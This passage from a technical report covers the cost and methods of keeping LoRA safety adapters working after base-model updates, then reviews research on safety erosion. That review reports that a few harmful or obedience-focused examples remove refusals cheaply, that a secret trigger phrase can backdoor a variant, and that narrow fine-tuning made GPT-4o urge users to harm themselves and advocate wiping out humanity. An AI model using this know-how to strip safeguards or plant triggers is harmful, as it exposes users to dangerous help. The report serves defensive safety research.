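annual cost = updates × variants × (training + data renewal + testing)

The formula is a simplification, because variants may share data or tests. It is still useful for finding out which expense matters most.

Training accounts for most of the cost when there are very many variants. Xu and colleagues give the example of a company with 2,000 adapters, each needing about four hours of training on one data-centre GPU. Retraining them all after a single base-model update takes about 8,000 GPU-hours, or about $24,000 at the rental price of $3 an hour assumed earlier.

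Four hours may be too low an estimate for large datasets. On the researchers' server, which had eight professional GPUs, training an adapter from scratch to classify film reviews took 9.5 hours with 67,349 examples. An adapter for MMLU took nearly 55 hours, and all six of their adapters together took about 210 hours. The company would therefore also have to keep the old model running or do without the adapted services during retraining.

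Even for this company, labor could easily cost more than GPUs. Checking every adapter for an hour each, at $30 an hour, would cost $60,000.

A school system or ministry with one safety variant needs far less training for its adapter. Chen and colleagues retrained a personal adapter for a 4-billion-parameter model on a phone in ten minutes, using about 5% of the battery, though a typical user had only 83 examples. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 5,000 examples, the earlier estimate was at most about $5 a run. The following budget for one update uses that figure and assumes the other amounts.

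| Expense | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Five runs at $5 | $25 |
| Data renewal | 500 new or revised examples, three minutes each at $30 an hour | $750 |
| Automated tests | A judge model labels 5,000 answers | $25 |
| Reading changed answers | 1,000 answers, one minute each at $30 an hour | $500 |
| Red-teaming | Two people for a week, 80 hours at $50 an hour | $4,000 |
| Total | | $5,300 |

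Testing accounts for 85% of the total cost and training for less than 1%. With two updates a year, the variant costs $10,600 a year to keep current. If training cost ten times as much, each update would cost only $225 more. If the organisation halved the red-teaming, testing would still account for about three-quarters of the total cost.

The budget includes five training runs because the best settings can change with the base model. Chen and colleagues found that retraining worked best with eight passes through the data on Qwen3.5-2B and two passes on Qwen3.5-4B. A developer who reruns the old script unchanged may get a worse variant and blame the new model.

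The data shouldn't normally need replacing, since a harmful request and a good refusal remain the same text whichever model is trained on them. However, the method of Lee and colleagues trains a model on refusals it generated itself, so a new base would have to generate new ones, which takes little work. New kinds of attack and changes in the organisation's rules also require new data, and these take more human work. They would arise without a base-model update too, but an update is a convenient time to deal with them.

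To retrain an adapter, the organisation must also still have the training data. Chen and colleagues designed Heirloom for phones that have deleted a user's old choices for privacy. A ministry could also lose its training examples if they came from real conversations that it had to delete, or if a contractor kept them. The training examples, settings, test prompts and past results are worth archiving with the adapter, because retraining after the next update will require all of them.

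Converting an old adapter instead of retraining it reduces only the cost of training, which in these figures is already the smallest part of the budget for a single safety variant. The converted adapter still needs the same tests. Conversion is more attractive for a company with thousands of adapters, or for anyone who no longer has the training data.

### Staying on the old base

Ignoring an update is often the cheapest response. Unlike the model built into Apple's devices, a downloaded open-weight model doesn't change, so the old base and its adapter will keep giving the answers that the organisation tested. Taking only every second update halves the recurring cost in the formula.

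Staying on the old base model means users go without the new one's improvements. Apple reports that when human graders compared its 2026 on-device model with the 2025 version on text tasks, they preferred the new one on 45.6% of prompts and the old one on 23.3%. The new model was therefore better overall, but far from every answer improved. An improvement of this size may justify a few thousand dollars of retesting for a chatbot that has to explain difficult subjects. A separate guard model only has to label text, so its owner can usually wait longer to update, as NVIDIA did with its guards for Llama-3.1-8B.

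A variant that stays on an old base will still need successive patches against new attacks, as in the experiments by Mou and colleagues. A fixed base makes patching easier because the developer can compare each patched version directly with the last. But the old model's general abilities will not improve, and hosting companies may eventually stop offering it. An organisation that rents access to a shared copy of the base should find out how much notice it would get of a withdrawal, since it could otherwise end up in the same position as Apple's developers.

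Before retraining, it makes sense to run the automated tests, which cost $25 in the budget above, on the new base without any adapter. The developer may have improved the model's refusals enough that the variant is no longer necessary, which would save the whole recurring cost. If the new base falls short, the organisation can keep the old variant in service while it trains and tests a replacement. This takes extra memory for a second model, but users keep a tested version until the replacement passes.

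## Reusing an old adapter on a new base model

Retraining an adapter takes little computing, but it requires the original training data, and a company with thousands of adapters has to retrain each one. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to carry an old adapter over to a new base model. Some add its weights to the new model, unchanged or adjusted. Others have the old model label examples for training the new one. Nearly all their experiments measured accuracy on ordinary tasks or the style of generated images, so they are only indirect evidence about refusals.

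### Adding the old weights unchanged

The cheapest option is to attach the old adapter to the new model and do nothing else. Khan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PortLLM*, propose this for organisations that cannot easily retrain, for instance because privacy law restricts access to the medical records in their training data. It needs only the old adapter and a new base model whose matrices have the same shapes. If W′ is an updated weight matrix and BA is the old correction (leaving out LoRA's scaling factor), the adapted matrix is simply

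W′ + BA

The researchers trained adapters for seven tasks on Mistral-7B. They then simulated an update by training the base model further on the OpenOrca instruction dataset, and attached the old adapters to the updated model.

| Task | Updated model alone | With old adapter | With retrained adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (reading) | 87.5% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 82.9% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
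| MRPC (recognising paraphrases) | 74.8% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| RTE (logical inference) | 75.1% | 89.2% | 89.9% |
| WNLI (logical inference) | 57.7% | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 75.1% | 85.0% | 86.1% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 15.2% | 41.3% | 35.0% |

On six of the tasks, the old adapter scored within about a point of a retrained one or slightly higher. In mathematics it scored more than six points higher. Merging an adapter took about 30 seconds, while training one for film reviews took 41 GPU-hours. The old adapters also added between 1.7 and 20.7 points after an update that changed every weight, although Khan and colleagues give no retrained results for that model.

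Their explanation is less convincing than their results. They compared each old adapter with a retrained one and called the difference negligible because the complete adapted weights were, on average, 136 times larger. But any adapter is tiny next to the weights it corrects. Two adapters of size 0.1 that made exactly opposite corrections would differ by 0.2, and the adapted weights in this experiment, at about 16.8, would still be 84 times larger than that. A fairer test would compare the difference with the size of the adapter.

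Direct copying also worked much worse in the refresh described in the previous section, where it lost 7.2 points. That was a real release by Alibaba, and Chen and colleagues note that it changed both the model's weights and how the model encodes word positions. The simulated updates probably changed the model less. Most of the tasks in the table also have only two possible answers, and part of what an adapter teaches is to answer in the required form. The ability to follow that form may survive an update more easily than a judgement about which requests are harmful.

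*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) extends the idea to models whose developers changed every weight:

new fine-tuned model = new base + (old fine-tuned model − old base)

This requires no new training. The paper reports substantial gains, including on tasks in particular languages, and finds that the resulting model can also be a better starting point for further fine-tuning. The transfer works best when the two base versions are "linearly connected", which roughly means that mixing their weights in any proportion gives a model about as good as either. A developer could check this with little compute by averaging the two versions' weights and testing the result. For a safety variant, the drawback is that the difference contains everything the old fine-tuning taught, including tone, format and any over-refusal, so a developer can't use it to transfer only the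 refusals.

### Reweighting the adapter and training briefly

ReLoRA, the method Xu and colleagues propose, adjusts the old adapter before retraining it. It needs the old adapter, the weights of both base models and labelled examples of the task. The developer subtracts the old base weights from the new ones to get the base-model change, and compresses this change to the adapter's rank. The starting point for training is then

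starting adapter = α × (compressed base-model change) + β × (old adapter)

Here α and β are adjustable weights, and α is unrelated to the scaling constant in LoRA's formula. A search program tries 20 pairs of values on 512 held-out examples, using the results so far to choose the next pair. On MMLU, this took about 76 minutes, while trying 100 pairs on a regular grid took nearly six hours.

Training then has two stages. Both add a penalty to the usual loss, proportional to the squared distance between the adapter and its starting point. The penalty is strong in the first stage, which keeps the adapter close to what it already does well, and a tenth as strong in the second.

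These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B after a simulated update with OpenOrca. 20News is the topic-sorting test from the previous section.

| Adapter | 20News | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (α = 1, β = 1) | 35.6% | 52.4% |
| Tuned weights | 77.2% | 73.4% |
| New adapter trained from scratch | 76.2% | 81.4% |
| Old adapter copied, then trained | 76.4% | 82.5% |
| ReLoRA after training | 76.6% | 83.9% |

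The best weights were α = 0.6 and β = 1.9 for 20News, and α = 0.3 and β = 1.8 for MMLU. Tuning the weights was enough to match a newly trained adapter on 20News, but fell eight points short on MMLU. With the training, the MMLU score exceeded that of the newly trained adapter.

The poor results with equal weights may exaggerate the damage done by direct copying. Xu and colleagues present equal weights as equivalent to direct copying, but their procedure attaches the starting adapter to the new base model, which already contains the base-model change. If they tested equal weights this way, they added the change twice, and direct copying would correspond to α = 0. Adding it twice would help explain why the search never chose an α above 0.7. It would also fit the results of Khan and colleagues, who updated the same Llama model with the same dataset. On four other tasks, the adapters they copied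 scored at most 1.4 points below their accuracy before the update.

The reported speed-up of up to 8.9 times is for reaching 91% accuracy on one task, MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. ReLoRA took 8 hours and training from scratch took 71. But the paper lists only 46.5 hours for the entire from-scratch run on MNLI, so the two measurements don't agree. Across complete runs on all six tasks, including the search, ReLoRA reduced the total from 210 hours to 91, a speed-up of 2.3 times. Copying the old adapter and then training it in the usual way took 111 hours, so most of the saving came from simply reusing the old adapter.

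Chen and colleagues found that starting with a copied adapter was no better than starting with a general film-tagging adapter already trained for the new base model. The ReLoRA experiments used a blank adapter as the comparison. If someone has already published a general safety adapter for the new model, it may well be a better starting point than the organisation's own old adapter.

Tuning a safety adapter this way may make it refuse more harmless requests, because the search consistently made the old adapter stronger. If the held-out examples were all harmful requests, the search would not penalise these refusals, so the examples should include harmless requests that look suspicious. ReLoRA also needs the training data, and an organisation that still has the data for a single safety variant can retrain it from scratch for about $25, the price of the five runs in the earlier budget.

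### Mapping weights from one model to another

Other methods try to translate the adapter itself, using only the weights of the two models. They rely on singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a weight matrix into simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece works like a rank-1 adapter. It measures how strongly the input matches a pattern v, multiplies the result by a strength σ, and adds that much of a pattern u to the output. The pieces are ordered from largest σ to smallest. If two versions of a model have similar patterns, a developer can try to describe the old adapter using the patterns they share.

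Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-X*, designed an adapter specifically for this purpose at Qualcomm, the chip company. LoRA-X keeps the 320 strongest patterns of each matrix fixed and trains only changes to their strengths, or 320 numbers per matrix. To move the adapter, the developer projects it onto the new model's patterns:

new correction = UUᵀ × (old correction) × VVᵀ

The columns of U and V are the new matrix's output and input patterns. The projection keeps the part of the correction that those patterns can represent and discards the rest. The researchers apply the projection only in layers where the two models' patterns are similar enough.

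Most tests of LoRA-X used image generators. Images from a "blue fire" style adapter moved from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a slimmed-down version of the same model scored 0.307 on a standard quality measure, compared with 0.296 for an adapter trained directly on the smaller model. An ordinary LoRA adapter moved by the same projection scored 0.247, compared with 0.315 for one trained directly. Moving adapters between different families of image models remained difficult.

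LoRA-X cannot make an existing adapter reusable, because the developer has to train the adapter in this special form from the start. Its basic version can only strengthen or weaken connections that the model already has. That may not be enough if safety training works by connecting a model's recognition of harm to a refusal, as some of the research described earlier suggests. The LoRA-X paper mentions a more flexible version that can combine patterns.

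*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes ProLoRA, the same team's method for moving ordinary LoRA adapters to a new base model. ProLoRA splits the old correction into one part along the old matrix's patterns and another outside them, then projects each onto the corresponding part of the new model. One transfer between image models took 271 seconds.

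The researchers measured how well an origami style had transferred by comparing the images with those from an adapter trained on the new model. The difference was 0.02 with ProLoRA, 0.17 with a copied adapter and 0.24 with no adapter. Repeated conversion can add to the error. In another test, moving the style through an intermediate model raised the difference from 0.0025 to 0.0045, although the difference barely changed for two other styles. An organisation that converts an adapter after every update should probably convert the original adapter each time.

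| Method | Tests on image models | Tests on language models |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA-X | Main experiments, on artistic styles | One small test, on writing prompts |
| ProLoRA | Main experiments, on styles, particular objects and faster generation | Two small tests, on describing data and summarising conversations |
| Cross-LoRA | None | All experiments, on question answering |

The small language tests of LoRA-X and ProLoRA both moved adapters between two stages of TinyLlama's training. In the summarising test, word overlap with the reference summaries was 28.3% for an adapter trained directly on the target model, 28.3% for one moved with ProLoRA and 26.2% for one that was simply copied. ProLoRA's projection recovered what copying lost, but two stages of one training run are much more alike than Qwen3 and Qwen3.5.

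Projection can remove parts of an adapter, but it cannot turn the adapter to follow a direction that has moved. In the invented example in the previous section, a refresh caused a 60-degree turn in the direction that marks harmful requests. If the new matrix's patterns cover both the old direction and the new one, projection leaves the adapter pointing in the old direction, and disguised requests still get through.

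Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, try to deal with this by calculating the transformation that best aligns the old model's patterns with the new model's, then using the aligned patterns for the projection. They aim to move adapters even between different families, such as Qwen and Llama, without any data or training. A transfer took six to nine minutes on a single GPU. But the method pairs patterns by strength, so it matches the fifth strongest in one model with the fifth strongest in the other, with no guarantee that the two have the same function.

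The researchers tested Cross-LoRA on four language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In the best case, a transferred adapter raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on difficult science questions from 71.4% to 75.2%, a relative gain of 5.26%. But in seven of the 16 results, accuracy changed by no more than 0.02%, as it would if the adapter had no effect.

Xia and colleagues report an average relative gain of 0.85% for transferred adapters and 0.98% for directly trained ones, but the 16 results they list average about 0.7% and 1.3%. Even direct training achieved so little that these tests are a poor way to tell whether a transfer worked.

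A mapped adapter can also be worse than no adapter. Chen and colleagues tried another mapping method, LoRASuite, for the change from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. They wrote their own implementation because the published code did not support these models. The new model tagged 26.3% of films correctly without an adapter and 8.9% with the mapped one. Training the mapped adapter on up to 100 labelled examples only raised accuracy to 26.2%. A safety adapter that failed this badly could damage the new model's ordinary answers and perhaps the refusals it already had.

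### Using the old model as a teacher

Distillation avoids having to match weights because it transfers only behaviour. In Heirloom, the system Chen and colleagues designed for phones, the phone runs the old model with its adapter on a set of prompts and records the probability of each possible answer. It then unloads the old model, loads the new one and trains a new adapter to give the same probabilities. The two models can have different layers and vocabularies, and they never have to be in memory together.

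The training minimises a measure of disagreement between the old model's probabilities, p, and the new model's, q:

disagreement = sum over all answers of p × ln(p/q)

Suppose an old guard model gives a message a 70% chance of being unsafe, while the new one gives it 40%. The disagreement is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6), or about 0.18. It falls to zero when the new guard also gives 70%. The new model can learn from the probabilities how close a case was, which it can't learn from a plain "unsafe" label. In the film-tagging experiments, using the full probabilities raised accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points over using only the teacher's top answer.

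The table shows film-tagging accuracy when the phone had kept the old film descriptions but not the user's tags.

| Update | Old model | New model after distillation | New model after retraining with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | 54.3% | 56.2% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | 58.9% | 59.5% | 61.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 57.0% | 56.7% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 58.9% | 58.1% | 58.3% |

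Distillation came within 1.7 points of retraining every time, including in the three generation changes, where direct copying is impossible or nearly useless. The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of prompts. With a general film-tagging model as the teacher, accuracy ended 10.6 to 15.0 points below the old personal model in the generation changes. With public film descriptions or ones written by the new model as prompts, accuracy was generally 1.5 to 3.1 points lower than with the user's own films.

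Distillation is useful mainly when the user's tags are no longer available, since it is slower and uses more battery than retraining with them. For the 4-billion-parameter update, distillation took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of the battery, while retraining took about 10 minutes and used 5%.

The method should suit guard models best, because they choose from a fixed list of labels, as the film taggers did. A chat model writes free text, so the new model has to learn from the old one's written answers. Chen and colleagues tested free-text output with news headlines, scoring each generated headline by its overlap with the one the user had written.

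| Update | Old model | After distillation | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | 12.7 | 12.3 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | 13.4 | 13.6 | 14.6 |

Distillation roughly preserved the old model's performance, but retraining clearly improved on it. Retraining used up to twice as many articles, which may explain some of the difference.

In the experiments by Lee and colleagues described earlier, training a reasoning model on another model's safety answers greatly reduced its reasoning accuracy. When the old adapter was made for a chat model and the new base is a reasoning model, it may therefore be better to use the old variant only to decide which requests to refuse, and have the new model write the refusals itself.

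The new model also learns the old model's mistakes. Heirloom preserved more of the old model's wrong answers than retraining did. If an old safety variant answers a certain kind of disguised request, its replacement may learn to answer it too, even if the new base model would have refused. A developer can reduce this risk by running the old variant's answers through a guard model and discarding the harmful ones before training.

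### Testing whether the refusals have moved

The experiments with PortLLM, ReLoRA, Cross-LoRA and Heirloom measured accuracy or overlap with a reference text, and those with LoRA-X and ProLoRA mostly measured image quality and style. None measured refusals. A style adapter changes every image, while a safety adapter has to change the answers to a small share of requests and leave the rest unchanged. A conversion could therefore preserve average accuracy and still lose the refusals.

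A direct test gives the same plainly harmful, disguised and harmless prompts to four versions of the model: the old and new base models, each with and without the adapter. The results below are invented.

| Version | Plainly harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old base | 20% | 45% | 2% |
| Old base with original adapter | 3% | 10% | 4% |
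| New base | 4% | 30% | 2% |
| New base with converted adapter | 3% | 26% | 9% |

This conversion failed, but a tester who compared the two adapted models only on plainly harmful requests, the easiest test, would miss the failure because both models answer 3% of them. The new base model answers only 4% of these requests without any adapter, so the converted adapter contributes almost nothing here. On disguised requests, the original adapter lowered harmful compliance by 35 points and the converted one by 4. The converted adapter also raised over-refusal by 7 points, compared with 2 for the original.

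With 500 prompts of each kind, the four versions would produce 6,000 answers. A judge model could label them for about $30 at the price assumed in the earlier budget. The margin of error would be about 2 percentage points for a rate of 5% and 4 for a rate of 30%, so the small improvement on disguised requests might be due to chance. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt would be more precise and would also show which refusals had disappeared.

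Counting how many answers the converted adapter changes is also useful. If it changes almost none, it is probably inert, as some of the Cross-LoRA transfers may have been. A short test of general ability would catch the opposite fault, a breakdown like the one LoRASuite caused on Phi-4-mini.

The organisation should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. Chen and colleagues did this for their film taggers. They accepted an average loss of up to two points, as long as the lower end of the uncertainty range was no worse than a four-point loss. A school might accept a similar loss on requests for pirated films but none on requests about self-harm.

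If the training data still exist, the test should include a fifth version, the new base model with a freshly trained adapter. Training that adapter costs about $25 for a single safety variant, so a converted adapter would be worth using only if it performed at least as well.

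## What fine-tuning on harmful data does to an aligned model

A safety variant can lose its refusals even if its base model never changes. Safety erosion is the weakening of a model's refusals by later fine-tuning. It may be deliberate, because someone wants harmful answers, or a side effect of training the model for ordinary work.

### How few harmful examples it takes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) established the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* with two chat models. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosts and lets customers fine-tune online, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat.

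The researchers trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. They then gave it 330 different harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses with the worst rating.

| Model | Before | After 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
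| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. The test instructions were not in the training data, so the models must have become more likely to answer harmful requests in general.

Qi and colleagues used full fine-tuning for the Llama results above. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used LoRA to undo the safety training of a model ten times larger for less than $200 (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023). These models are old, but the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026) still described protections added after pretraining as often cheap to undo, although the effort varies and is not always clear.

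Screening the training data offers only limited protection. OpenAI's checks flagged none of the 100 harmful examples, although GPT-4 flagged all of them. But even GPT-4 did not flag ten other examples that aimed to make the models more obedient and contained nothing openly harmful. Training on these ten raised the share of worst-rated responses to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama.

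Qi and colleagues also trained the models on three popular datasets not designed to cause harm. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains instructions about images.

| Harmless dataset | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

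The loss of safety was smaller than with harmful data, but a company that fine-tunes a model for customer service would have no reason to expect any. In both models, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so an average can understate the loss in a particular category. The next section covers later studies of harmless data.

A safety variant downloaded from a stranger may also have been trained to behave harmfully when a prompt contains a secret phrase. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the worst-rated answers to only 4.2% of the test instructions, but to 63.3% of them when the researchers added such a phrase. An ordinary safety test would probably have missed this. It is safer to get a variant from a reputable maker, or to check published data and train one on it.

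Several of the same researchers summarised the results for policymakers in Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). They advise governments to focus more on how people use models and on reducing risks than on whether a model is open or closed, because a fine-tuning service makes a closed model's risks more like an open one's. They add that no existing remedy is guaranteed to stop people from making harmful versions of either.

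The brief overstates the case when it says safeguards are as easy to bypass in closed models as in open ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) points out that a provider that hosts fine-tuning keeps controls it would lose by releasing the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that attackers may study open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

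### Why small updates can both add and remove refusals

Supervised fine-tuning works the same way whatever the examples contain. For each one, it adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −log p(answer | request)

where p is the probability that the model gives the answer in the training data. If that answer is a refusal, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. If the answer is harmful, the model becomes more likely to comply. LoRA saves the same memory in both cases.

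A small update can be enough to add refusals because an aligned model can often already recognise a harmful request, as the research described earlier suggests. A small update can also remove refusals, since a model that learned to write malware in pretraining doesn't have to be taught how. Stanford HAI's brief concludes that the harmful training mainly removed safeguards and exposed behaviour that was already there.

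As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a model refuses when its internal refusal signal reaches 7. A safety adapter adds 3 to the signal, and a later harmful update subtracts 6.

| Request | Base model | With safety adapter | After harmful update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 9 (refuses) | 12 (refuses) | 6 (answers) |
| Harmful but disguised | 5 (answers) | 8 (refuses) | 2 (answers) |
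| Harmless | 0 (answers) | 3 (answers) | −3 (answers) |

Removing refusals is easier than adding good ones because the update doesn't have to be as precise. If the safety variant's adapter added 8 instead of 3, the model would refuse the harmless request too. With the harmful update, the model answers the harmless request however much the update subtracts.

Qi and colleagues added safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' collection to 100 harmful examples and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mixture. The share of worst-rated responses fell from 91.8% with no safety examples to 72.1% with 10, 26.4% with 50 and 23.0% with 100. The share before fine-tuning was 1.8%, so the model became much less safe even when trained on equal numbers of safe and harmful examples. Someone who wants harmful answers would also have no reason to include the safety examples.

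Removing refusals also costs less than updating a safety variant. In the earlier budget for an update, training cost $25 and testing about $4,500. Someone removing refusals can skip most of the testing, because they may want only a few harmful answers. LoRA makes training cheaper for both, but training is a much larger share of the cost of removing refusals.

Preventing all further fine-tuning would also prevent people from making safety variants. Thinking Machines Lab lists two defensive uses of fine-tuning. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to make gpt-oss-safeguard, and the winning team in a US government cybersecurity contest trained a model to find and fix software flaws. Tamper-resistant training, which a later section covers, is meant to block harmful updates while allowing useful ones.

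### How capable a maliciously retrained model becomes

A refusal test measures whether a model will help with a harmful request, but not how useful that help would be. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied how much harm a skilled attacker could do with it. They argue that testing refusals in the released version is seriously flawed because attackers can retrain an open-weight model.

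Researchers at OpenAI simulated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They did not release the retrained versions.

Willingness and ability need separate tests. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge. Retraining substantially improved its biology results, partly because it stopped refusing. In the cybersecurity tests, the released model had never refused, and retraining made little difference. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

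Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained model was less capable overall than o3, which was below OpenAI's "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The retrained model matched the other open models on some biology tests and did slightly better on others. According to OpenAI's model card, the company's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss had not reached the High level.

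The comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over other open models, because the researchers did not retrain those models in the same way. But the tests may understate what gpt-oss could do, because most used harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones, and a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI also had an interest in a favourable result, although an outside organisation, SecureBio, helped run some of the biology tests, on which the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average.

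Thinking Machines Lab did a similar assessment of Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, in 2026. The company combined its own tests with a fine-tuning study of worst-case abilities and tests by four outside organisations. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes testing versions with their refusals suppressed. The company concluded that Inkling did not materially increase risk beyond that of the open models already available.

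Both companies relied heavily on comparisons with existing open models, and those models keep improving. Each new release can add little risk while the total grows considerably over several years. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend also judging a model's absolute risk.

Adding refusals to an open model doesn't lower this worst-case risk. Wallace and colleagues note that ordinary training in science or cybersecurity may increase dangerous abilities as a by-product, which could raise the risk, so the maker of a variant with these specialist skills should test for such abilities.

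### Misbehaviour beyond the training subject

A model that has merely lost its refusals gives harmful answers only to harmful requests. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow, flawed data makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions, including harmless ones.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered that training on narrow harmful data can make a model misaligned more broadly when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. Other researchers have since produced the same effect by training models on incorrect advice on various subjects, and even with rank-1 adapters. Some researchers think the training strengthens a misaligned persona already present in the model, while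 others attribute the effect to the intent that the data imply or to the training process.

Most studies measure emergent misalignment with one number, the share of bad answers to a short list of questions. In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately: abusive content, hostility to humanity, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, false statements and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

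The researchers trained 104 LoRA adapters, one for each combination of eight open-weight models and 13 datasets. They tested each model before and after training, using a benchmark of 3,202 items but leaving out those on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The controls barely changed, which is strong evidence that the bad answers caused the misbehaviour.

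The researchers calculated each change as

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model misbehaves every time. If a model's deception rate rises from 60% to 80%, the shift is 0.5, because the rate rose 20 points out of a possible 40. These are the averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Shift across all behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content | Change in refusal rate, in points |
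|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

The two Gemma 3 models refused slightly more often after training but also became much more deceptive. A developer who measured only refusals might have thought the training had made the models safer.

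The usual short list, the original eight questions, can also miss changes. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to these questions on average, yet their discrimination shift was 0.18. Scores on the questions correlate fairly well (0.84) with the overall size of the change, so they are useful for a quick check. They are less useful for identifying which behaviour changed, because 68% of adapter pairs with identical scores differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

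Qwen3.8-27B may be less resistant to harmful fine-tuning than it looks. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention, and the adapters did not change the parts of the other 48 that move information between words. Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA may therefore have less effect on this model. If so, a safety adapter of the same design might also have little effect.

The other scores are also approximate, because the researchers trained only one adapter for each combination of model and dataset, and judge models graded the open-ended answers. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be due to reduced ability.

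The researchers chose datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, so a typical company's data would probably do less damage. Still, a company that fine-tunes a safety variant should check its training answers for errors as well as harmful content, and test the fine-tuned model on both ordinary questions and harmful requests.

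## Loss of refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data

Most people who fine-tune an open model want it to get better at a job such as answering customers or writing code, and their training data is harmless. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that this kind of training can also weaken refusals. In some later studies, a hundred ordinary examples removed most of a model's refusals, while in others the fine-tuned model ended up about as safe as it began.

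### Which harmless data weaken refusals

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight aligned models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families, each with between 8 and 32 billion parameters.

Three of the five training datasets contain general instructions with answers: Alpaca and Dolly, which Qi and colleagues also used, and Code-Alpaca, which covers programming. The other two contain questions with one correct answer: GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (medical exams). For each model and dataset, the researchers trained a rank-16 adapter on 1,600 examples. They repeated each run with three random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples, for a total of 120 adapters. They also fully fine-tuned two of the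 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on only the instruction datasets, which added 18 versions.

A judge model then labelled each version's answers to 288 harmful requests. Cao and colleagues counted refusals as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions. This table covers the adapters for seven of the models. It omits a Qwen model that has a different design but behaved similarly.

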